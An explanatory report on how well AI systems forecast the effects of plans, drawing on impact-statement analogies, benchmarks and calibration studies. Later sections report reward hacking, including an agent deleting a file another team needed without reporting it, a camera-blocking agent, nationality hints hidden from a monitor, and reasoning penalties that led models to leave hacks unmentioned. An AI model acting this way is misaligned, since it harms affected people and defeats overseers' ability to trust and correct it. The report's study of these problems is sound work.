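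Forecasts for intermediate dates would also bring the first feedback sooner. At Hinkley Point C, most forecasts of where workers would live covered only the peak, so nobody could test them in the early years. But early results can be falsely reassuring. The number of workers at Hinkley was only slightly above the forecast at first, and the large error appeared years later. For acid drainage from a mine, people have to wait for the outcome itself, because no early measurement can substitute for it.

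## How well do AI systems forecast the effects of plans?

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as professional forecasters, but they are less reliable at predicting the results of their own actions. When researchers asked agents to estimate their chance of success before starting a task, the estimates were too high on average. AI systems can also draft sections of an impact statement, but the published scores for those drafts measure how well they match what human experts wrote, which is little evidence of how well the systems forecast.

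Suppose an AI agent is planning someone's drive to a hospital appointment. It might have to make three kinds of forecast:

| Ability | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting world events | Will a crash close the ring road this afternoon? | Wait and see |
| Forecasting what an action will do | If the car takes the back road, when will it arrive? | Compare the trip with the same trip by the ring road |
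| Forecasting its own success | How likely is the agent to get the passenger there on time? | Compare its stated probabilities with its results over many trips |

An official reading a plan mainly wants to know what the action will do. The agent's probability of success covers only part of this, because a plan can achieve its goal and still do damage.

### World events

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between people and bots, which are programs that use language models to answer forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but this is a statistical tie, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

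The bots had been well behind a year earlier:

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The tie applies only to the team of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals. Someone who picks a bot without checking its record should expect worse forecasts than the top team's.

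Other evidence supports this. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. It applies less to the Metaculus contest, which has used a human team in each round.

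In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, and de Neufville had come to think they were close to the best human forecasters.

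These contests are in several ways easier than forecasting for an impact statement. A typical question in the spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Someone else had already decided what to forecast, when to measure it and what would count as an answer. Forecasters had years of past figures to start from, and the result was due within months. Their forecasts also had no effect on how many vehicles Tesla delivered.

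Better event forecasts could still improve the parts of a plan that depend on outside events. The coal mines in British Columbia produced fewer jobs than promised largely because their owners closed them when coal prices fell. But forecasting those jobs well would have required predicting coal prices over the next two decades, and a bot's good record on questions that resolve within four months does not show that it could do that.

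### What an action will do

*DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage a person's day of driving in a simulated city. The city changes minute by minute, with traffic and queues fitted partly to real data. In one example, a user has to take an elderly parent to a 13:30 hospital appointment and, on the way, adds a supermarket stop. The user must be home by 15:30 with enough fuel for the next day's commute. The agent can look up traffic forecasts at any time, but it learns of a crash only when the car is within about 1.5 kilometres of it.

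Eight agents each planned and carried out the same 144 days. To score a day, Hu and colleagues converted time, lateness and money into equivalent minutes of driving and compared the total with that of a reference planner that knew everything about the day in advance. A finished day scored 100 if its total was no higher than the reference planner's, and the score halved for every 10% above that. An unfinished day scored 0. GPT-6 Sol's median finished day had a total 11% above the reference planner's, which gives a score of 100 × 2^(−1.1), or 47.

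Hu and colleagues then gave the agents a simulator for trying out plans before acting:

| Agent | Average score alone | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 50.7 | 59.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.5 | 44.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15.1 | 30.9 |
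| **Average** | **34.6** | **48.2** |

Without the simulator, most agents finished nearly all their days but wasted a lot of the user's time. GPT-6 Sol finished 143 of the 144 days. A program that followed traffic forecasts and rerouted by fixed rules scored 41.1, higher than every agent except GPT-6 Sol, though the next few agents scored only slightly lower.

Each day, an even simpler program chose the best plan according to the morning's forecast and kept to it. All 144 plans worked on paper, but 31 failed in the simulated city, usually because the user missed an appointment. A reviewer who checked only whether the steps of each plan fitted together would have approved all 144.

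#### Replaying the same day

Whenever an agent in the simulator heard of a crash ahead and chose a detour, Hu and colleagues also replayed the same day with the car staying on its original route. The difference in arrival time was the effect of the detour. Auditors of real projects can't rerun events this way, so they have to estimate such effects from a control site.

GPT-6 Sol took a detour at 57 of 60 crash alerts. The detour was faster in 23 cases and slower in 23. For every agent, the median detour lost a little time. For most agents, the average detour saved time, because a few detours avoided closed roads and saved a lot. But the agents could not tell those cases from the many where staying on the road would have been just as good.

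#### Is the problem really forecasting?

Hu and colleagues conclude that agents usually have the information they need but "misjudge what a plan will do". The detours support this, but some of the other failures have different explanations.

On most days, the Claude models had the user leave at the earliest permitted minute. Before fixed appointments, their user waited at the door for about an hour, compared with three minutes for the reference planner's user. The early departures could reflect either a bad forecast of the journey time or a preference for being early. The prompts did not specify how much an hour's wait would count against the agents. The Claude models got users to about 95% of appointments on time, and some users would happily accept the wait.

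For six of the eight agents, the most common failure was arriving home with too little fuel or charge for the next day. The eight agents failed on 155 of 1,152 days, and on 94 of those days this was the only reason. Several of the agents had mentioned the next day's commute in their notes. Hu and colleagues tested a one-sentence reminder on three agents, and it cut these failures by 40% to 68%, which suggests that the agents had lost track of the requirement.

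For the Claude models, the wording of the task also mattered. The instructions allowed a shortfall of up to 10% of the minimum reserve. The Claude models planned to arrive just inside that limit and often ended up just outside it. One arrived 0.63 litres short when the limit was 0.6. When Hu and colleagues deleted the sentence about the allowance but kept the same scoring, Sonnet 5.5's failures of this kind fell from about six to two in a set of 60 days. A mine designed to barely meet a water-quality standard has the same problem, because a small error in the wrong direction breaks the standard.

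#### How much did the simulator help?

The agent could propose up to four plans. The simulator ran each plan to the end of the day in a copy of the city, using only information the agent could have had, and recommended the cheapest one that worked. The agent had to use the simulator before starting and again whenever events departed from the plan, but it could ignore the recommendation.

All eight agents improved with the simulator. Failures caused only by low fuel or charge fell from 94 to 17, and users waited less before appointments. But users were also late more often. GPT-6 Sol got them to 93% of appointments on time without the simulator and only 75% with it.

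Hu and colleagues then changed parts of the procedure to find out where the gain came from. When agents had to predict the results themselves instead of using the simulator, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 29.6 to 24.1, while GPT-6 Luna's rose from 27.5 to 34.0, compared with 44.3 using the full simulator. So the agents could propose good plans but were poor at predicting which would turn out best.

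Part of the improvement came from how the simulator ranked plans, not from its forecasts. It used the same cost formula that Hu and colleagues used for scoring, which the agents did not have. Without that formula, the average gain shrank, though more than half remained. Forecasting was also unusually easy because the simulator was a copy of the city it was predicting, whereas a model of a real estuary leaves out processes that nobody has measured.

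Its advice also wasn't always better than the agent's own judgment. When Hu and colleagues forced GPT-6 Sol to follow every recommendation, the agent's score fell from 50.7 to 40.6, because the agent had been better than its adviser at choosing when to leave.

#### When accurate simulations did not help

In an earlier experiment, access to a simulator made most agents slightly worse. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way to a target, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before making a move, an agent could try it in an exact copy of its surroundings, so the simulator's predictions were accurate.

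Averaged over the nine models, the success rate fell from 37% without the simulator to 33% with it. Two models improved, one stayed the same and six did worse. These four show the range:

| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
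| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |

Simulation helped in some cases. GPT-5 crossed the lake in 89% of attempts with access to the simulator and 77% without. But agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. Forcing agents to simulate every move lowered their scores further.

Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about pictures, and a video generator they could use to show how a scene might change. GPT-5 never used it, and access to the generator hardly changed any model's accuracy. Models that used it often did so to illustrate the answer they already favoured, and it could produce a plausible video of a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and comparing them.

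They also found that agents succeeded less often when they ran more simulations. This may be because agents run more simulations on hard tasks, rather than because simulating causes failure.

Several differences could explain why a simulator helped in the driving study but not in the earlier one. The driving agents were newer. Their simulator ran whole plans and recommended one, while the agents in the earlier study saw the result of a single move and had to work out what it meant. The recommendation clearly helped some driving agents. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached only 32.2 because it ignored cheaper plans that it had just simulated. Similarly, BP's worst-case estimate in the Gulf was in the plan but did not affect the decision.

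Both studies judged agents by how well they acted, and neither scored a written forecast of the consequences. They also checked only effects on the agent's own task. For example, a driving agent could fail by running out of fuel, but sending traffic past a school didn't count as a failure. We therefore can't tell from the results how often an agent would notice a side effect nobody asked about.

### An agent's own success

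Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' forecasts of their own success more directly in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. Before work started, a model read the task and the existing code, without being able to run or change anything, and estimated the chance that an agent using the same model would succeed. Tests of the finished code then determined whether the agent had succeeded.

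| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate before starting | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.77 | 0.17 |

All three models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. A user with a record of earlier tasks could have estimated the actual success rate and made better forecasts than the agents did, though nobody knows that rate before the first task.

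An overconfident forecaster can still be useful if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it goes on to complete than to those it fails. Kaddour and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen completed task had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 50%. Claude scored 64%, GPT 62% and Gemini 53%, but with only 100 tasks, even the two higher figures are barely distinguishable from guessing.

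The models were still overconfident after seeing the finished code. In one task, a model gave the agent a 45% chance of success before the work started, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the plausible-looking result, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Telling the reviewing models to look for bugs lowered their average overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points, but every model was still overconfident by at least 20 points on average.

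The bug-finding instruction lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates calibrated them much better than the instruction did. Like the uplifts for British transport projects, such a correction fixes the average error but doesn't show which job will go wrong. It also requires a record of earlier outcomes.

Consulting several models gave limited protection against wrong forecasts. Before the work started, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The reviewers in the Gulf had also agreed with one another, because they had all relied on the same spill estimate.

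*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found overconfidence in every model tested, although most models could rank tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. The models made roughly sensible decisions about whether to attempt a task given their estimates of success, so their poor choices came mainly from those estimates. After seeing examples of their own failures, only some models became less overconfident and chose better.

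*Blind Spots* (October 2026) gives results for newer models on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by too little. GLM-5.2's error is much smaller than those in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not show that calibration is improving.

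#### Training on outcomes

Agents can learn to give better estimates if their training scores those estimates against what happened. In Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a small model acted in a simulated household and stated, with each action, the probability that it would complete the whole task. After each attempt, the training rewarded the model for completing the task and for the accuracy of its probabilities, measured by a version of the Brier score.

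The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the model completed tasks about as often as before. In a related experiment with recorded shopping tasks, six different scoring formulas produced similar improvements, while a model trained without any of them ranked its chances of success about as well as random guessing would.

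The model mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A reviewer could use such a model's estimates to decide which kinds of task need a closer look, but not to choose between two of its plans for the same task.

This training worked because each attempt, like a daily weather forecast, quickly ended in a clear success or failure. Forecasts can be scored only on outcomes that somebody has chosen to measure. If a well-calibrated agent predicts a 90% chance that its code will pass the tests, the user still does not know whether the code will slow down another program that the tests don't cover. The equivalent in the sewage works example would be forecasting that the lamps will disinfect the water without considering the shellfish.

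### AI-drafted impact statements

AI systems have also started drafting the documents that contain consequence forecasts. PermitAI is a project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. OpenAI says the Energy Department's Office of Policy funds it. PNNL and OpenAI created a set of drafting tests called DraftNEPABench. PNNL (2026) presents the work as a way to help federal agencies quickly turn complex data and old documents into draft statements.

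*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 tests based on sections of 22 published impact statements. Nineteen experts who had worked on such statements wrote the instructions and marking schemes. For each test, they gave the AI agent the source documents for the published section and told it what to cover. In one test, the agent had to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory in five paragraphs, including what the public can see of the site at night.

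Each agent wrote five drafts per test, usually taking about 8 to 14 minutes per draft. Three language models scored every draft from 1 to 5, using the experts' marking scheme and the published section as the reference answer. For 25 of the tests, the experts also marked each agent's highest-scoring draft.

| Agent | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall | Experts' overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
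| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 | 3.43 |

The experts judged several of Claude Code's drafts to be as good as the published section or better. Some of Codex CLI's drafts would have taken longer to fix than to write from scratch. The agents used models from 2025, so current models may well score higher. Tri-Cities Business News quotes Anurag Acharya, who led the research, as calling the results "promising", and they are promising as a test of drafting.

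#### What "accuracy" means here

In these tests, accuracy means that a draft contains the right facts for the case, judged mainly against the published section. For Los Alamos, those facts include the size of the site and the distance to the nearest person outside it, which a marker can check today. Nobody compared any of the drafts' forecasts with what happened after the project went ahead.

Most of the sections also contain little forecasting. Acharya and colleagues classified 100 of them:

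| Type of section | Number |
|---|---|
| Present conditions | 53 |
| Environmental consequences | 25 |
| Both | 15 |
| Purpose, alternatives or mitigation | 7 |

So only about 40 of the 100 are mainly or partly about consequences. Even in those, the agent worked from the source documents for the published section, so it could often restate a forecast that specialists had already made.

An agent could therefore earn full marks by repeating a wrong forecast from the published statement. If the tests had included the forecast of 4,600-barrel spills in the Gulf, an agent that repeated the figure would have matched the reference answer, while one that warned of a far larger blowout might have lost marks despite being closer to the truth. The language models also marked some agents down for finding more recent facts online than the published section contained, although the human experts had instructions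 to accept such updates.

The marking scheme could also discourage warnings about uncertainty. Its clarity criterion rewards text that is "objective, formal, and nonspeculative", and some markers might count a warning that a liner could leak as speculation. In Norway, most such warnings disappeared when assessors condensed technical reports into impact statements. An AI system condensing the same reports could preserve them, but these scores don't show whether it would.

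Researchers could test an AI agent's forecasts on projects whose results are already known. For example, they could give the agent the studies that consultants wrote before one of the 25 US mines opened, ask for the probability that the mine would pollute the groundwater, and score the answer against later measurements. However, the model's training data might include reports of the pollution. Researchers could avoid this by using only results that appeared after training ended, but they would then have far fewer projects to test.

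## Which of these errors would AI forecasts share?

AI forecasts could share all five of the main errors in human ones: selection, a slant towards approval, vagueness, omission and untested mitigation. Selection is the most certain, because it requires only imperfect forecasts and a choice between plans. A slant towards approval depends on how developers train the system, and training experiments have produced similar behaviour. The other three depend considerably on what reviewers ask for.

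| Error | When an AI system would share it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whenever it submits the best-looking of several drafts | A fresh forecast of the chosen plan from a separate forecaster |
| Favourable slant | When training rewards approval | Rewarding accuracy heavily, or using a forecaster with no stake in approval |
| Vagueness | When the plan has no place for quantities or probabilities | Requiring testable predictions |
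| Omission | When an effect falls outside the task, or a summary drops it | A list of effects from someone who has not read the plan |
| Untested mitigation | When the plan relies on a safeguard that nobody has tried | Trying the safeguard first |

### Choosing the best of 100 plans

In the earlier selection example, officials approved projects with low forecasts of harm, and those projects did more harm than forecast even though every forecaster was honest. An AI system can make the same kind of selection before a reviewer sees the plans. The simulator in the driving study did this on a small scale when it ran up to four plans and recommended the cheapest one that worked.

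Suppose a system drafts 100 plans, forecasts the harm from each and submits the one with the lowest forecast. As before, the plans cause 50 units of harm on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the forecasting errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10. The forecasts therefore have a standard deviation of 14.14. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.508 standard deviations below the middle, so the average forecast for the submitted plan is:

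50 − 2.508 × 14.14 = 14.5

Half of that distance from 50 is error, so the actual harm is:

50 − 35.46 / 2 = 32.3

The reviewer approves a plan with a forecast of 14.5 and gets more than twice that much harm. The gap grows with the number of drafts:

| Plans drafted | Forecast for the submitted plan | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 28.2 | 39.1 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 32.3 |
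| 1,000 | 4.2 | 27.1 |

Comparing more drafts is still worthwhile, since the actual harm keeps falling. But a reviewer who doesn't know how many drafts the system compared can't tell how much to trust the forecast.

These figures assume that the real harms of the 100 plans are independent of one another, and that the 100 forecast errors are independent of the harms and of one another. Drafts from one model probably break both assumptions. A wrong belief that affects every draft equally can't influence which draft wins. When half of the error variance is shared like this, the winner is forecast to cause 19.3 units of harm on average but causes 29.5. The average gap is smaller than with independent errors, but the winner's forecast still contains the shared error.

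The drafts may also be minor variations on one idea. If their real harm has a standard deviation of only 3, the winning draft has a forecast harm of 23.8 but a real harm of 47.8, so nearly all of its apparent advantage is error.

A reviewer who knew these spreads could correct the forecast with a simple formula. Without a record of past plans, the reviewer can more easily get a new forecast of the winning plan from someone whose errors are unrelated to the first forecaster's. In the main example, that second forecast would average 32.3, the true figure.

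### How reward for approval favours persuasive forecasts

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the developers did not want. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

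Suppose an agent had to submit a plan for a job like that, and the plan had a 30% chance of deleting something another team needed. Reviewers might approve 40% of plans that state this risk and 90% of plans that put it at zero. If the agent earns a reward for each approval, training will favour plans that put the risk at zero, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Scoring the forecast afterwards helps only if accuracy has enough weight in the reward. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating zero. Suppose approval earns one point, and the penalty, multiplied by a weight *w*, applies only to plans that go ahead. The expected reward is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.21*w*) for the honest plan and 0.9 × (1 − 0.30*w*) for the false one, so the honest plan does better only if *w* is above about 2.7. A developer who gave accuracy a weight of 1 would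 still be training the agent to hide the risk.

None of the Gray Swan results measures slanted forecasts, and the differences between models suggest that slant is not inevitable. Slant may also be hard to measure. *Why do models task game*, a study of models that get credit without doing a task as intended, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. If forecasts also depend on such beliefs, their slant in tests may differ from their slant in ordinary use.

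### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes one reason for an agent to mislead its overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick that earns reward several steps later. Under myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), an action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score. The overseer gives that score before seeing the outcome, based on how useful the action seems likely to be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those the overseer expects to turn out well.

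The team at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on three tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | The agent wrote correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on hidden tests | Lower scores on the agent's own tests, better programs |
| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | The agent hinted at nationality in its summary and used the hint | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
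| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two | The agent pushed in one |

The loan task most resembles an impact statement, because a decision rests on a summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary said these figures gave her a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but left "very little disposable income" when it described her as English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so a monitor looking for it found almost nothing to penalise.

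#### MONA depends on the approver's foresight

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a plan if the approver can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

In the camera task, the researchers added random errors to the approver's judgement. The agent then had to plan further ahead to do the job well, but planning too far ahead led it to discover the camera trick. Even with large errors, some planning distances gave good performance without the trick.

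*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approver with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the original data, the agent used the camera trick in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with a perfect approver. With the best learned approver, the agent never used the trick, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect approver. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, so too little training may explain the poor result.

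#### MONA does not stop persuasion

Under MONA, the agent still gains if it can make the approver expect a good result. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that such manipulation can become more likely if the agent is allowed to argue for an action before the approver scores it. A plan submitted with a forecast is an argument of this kind. MONA therefore protects better against a trick spread over several steps than against a flattering forecast in a single document.

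MONA also conflicts with the usual advice to learn from outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a loan decision based on the summary, and the approval score depended on how good that decision was. With this score, the hints about nationality came back. Training an agent on how its plans turn out could improve its calibration, as it did in the simulated household, but could also bring back the tricks that MONA prevents.

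One way around this would be to train a separate forecaster on outcomes and reward the agent only for that forecaster's advance judgement. But the forecaster would have to be asked the right question. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might spot the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to reward the trick. A forecaster asked about harm to applicants might object to the same summary.

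Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for present systems, where developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking.

### When a penalty removes the warning

A reviewer who rejects every plan that mentions a risk may teach the system to stop mentioning risks. Google found something similar in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty fell on this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

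- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. That supports Google's view that the penalty led the model to leave more hacks unmentioned.

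The result shows that training can reduce disclosure without reducing the behaviour. The same could happen to forecasts if training punishes stated risks more reliably than actual harms. But this was one small run, and it tested the model's descriptions of what it was doing, not forecasts of a plan's effects. It also doesn't show that the model set out to conceal anything. Even at the end, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks.

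Mining regulators created a similar incentive because they generally could not approve a mine if its statement predicted water pollution. An AI system would have less reason to hide a risk if reviewers sometimes approved plans that disclosed risks, and if it were penalized more for undisclosed harms than for disclosed ones.

### Who decides what the reviewer reads?

A long plan needs a summary, and whoever writes the summary decides which effects the reviewer will consider. *The Friendly AI Game*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains an early version of this objection. A user, Alexandros, had proposed an AI that submits every plan to a simulation of its designer and carries out only those the designer would approve of. Another user imagined a plan of ten thousand tiny changes, each harmless, that together cause a catastrophe. The designer could not read them all, so the AI would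 have to pick out the consequences that matter. The user argued that an AI that could do this reliably would not need the designer's approval, and Alexandros admitted to having no answer.

ArisKatsaris replied that an AI can know a person might care about something without knowing how much. A mechanic tells a customer that a repair will cost $200 because only the customer can decide whether it is worth the money. A waitress who mentions the peanuts in the ice cream doesn't need to know whether the customer has an allergy.

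The reply shows that approval can be useful even when the AI writes the summary. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the waitress has a short list of ingredients and already knows peanuts are a common problem. An AI that flagged everything anyone might care about in ten thousand changes would produce another document too long to read. In the imagined plan, the harm also comes from the changes in combination, so no single change would seem worth flagging.

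Adding up the effects would reveal some of these cases. If each of ten thousand changes to a city's traffic lights delayed an ambulance by a tenth of a second, the list would look harmless, but the total delay would be almost 17 minutes. Ordinary software could calculate that from the full plan without relying on the AI's summary. But someone has to think of checking for ambulance delays first, and a simple total doesn't account for effects that make one another worse. Human assessors seldom considered such interactions either.

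Summaries can also leave out uncertainty, as the Norwegian ones did. An AI system has less reason to omit it, since it can produce both a summary and a full list of warnings within a minute, but the reviewer still has limited time to read them.

Other omissions occur before the agent writes its summary. An agent in the driving study could note the next day's commute and still bring the car home without enough fuel. The agent that deleted another team's file may never have checked who was using it. If so, even an honest forecast would have left out the harm. A second system could list the likely effects without seeing the first one's forecast. The reviewer could then compare the lists, but this works only if the two systems tend to miss different effects.

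### Vague forecasts and untried safeguards

Vagueness should be the easiest of the five errors to reduce. Human assessors often avoid numbers, but the bots in forecasting contests give a probability for every question. Plans in Osprey, the accelerator software, contain no forecast of side effects largely because the plan format has no field for one. Adding the field would produce a number, but the forecast may not be testable. For example, nobody can check "a 5% chance of problems" until someone defines a problem. A system rewarded for getting plans approved would also have a reason to choose wording that nobody can later prove wrong.

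Mitigation is often easier to test in software than in the physical world. If an agent plans to back up a database before changing it, it can restore the backup on a spare machine and check that the data are intact before making the change. A quick test can't confirm that the liner under a mine's waste will last 50 years. But an agent can promise to "monitor for errors" without showing that its monitoring would detect any. There is little direct evidence on how often agents' safeguards fail, but the programming agents' confidence in code that did not work is a reason not to rely on their assurances.

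Searching through many plans makes this problem worse. If the system overestimates some safeguards and underestimates others, plans that rely on the overestimated ones will seem the least harmful. The plan it picks from 100 drafts is therefore more likely than the average draft to depend on a safeguard that works less well than the system expects.

### Checks that are easier with AI

A reviewer can ask an AI system for the same forecast 50 times, each time in a new session. Widely varying answers suggest that the forecast is unreliable. The reviewer can also change one detail, such as whether the system believes the plan is its own or a competitor's. If the system consistently forecasts less harm when it believes the plan is its own, the difference directly measures its bias. Researchers studying railways could rarely measure bias this way because they could not see what forecasters privately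 believed.

Outcomes are often known quickly as well. A programmer who approves a dozen plans a day could see 20 outcomes in two days, while an environmental assessor might need 20 years. Some effects of software are slow to appear, though, such as a security hole that nobody finds for months.

Developers could run a random sample of rejected plans in a test copy of the system. This would provide outcomes for rejected proposals, which every audit of impact statements lacked, and show how much of the average error came from selection. It would work only for effects that the copy reproduces.

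A developer could also separate the forecaster from the proposer by having the forecasts made by a model that isn't rewarded when a plan is approved. The experiment in Gujarat made a similar change when it stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors.

Finally, the software can record every draft, tool call and forecast, so a reviewer could see that the submitted plan was the best of 100. A reviewer can learn less from the logs about why the system chose a plan. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Even a complete record of a system's written reasoning can leave out a shortcut it took, as Google's training run showed.

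### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Averaging several forecasts reduces error only to the extent that the errors differ. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far this is true of AI forecasters. They converted the correlation between the errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

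N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of one small model had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes them worth only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4. Forecasters from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, as in the plan example, averaging ten forecasts has these effects:

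| Ten forecasters | Correlation | Independent equivalent | Standard deviation of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Different model families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 8.5 |

Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference training, which steers a model towards answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger version also became more accurate, so developers have a good reason to keep the training. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

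The models had to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. This may have exaggerated how often they erred together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 real forecasting questions. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be "yes".

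Some of that 0.77 is luck. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.9, though neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, so the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline used to measure it. But difficulty does not seem to explain all of the similarity. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors even after allowing for their accuracy, and that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

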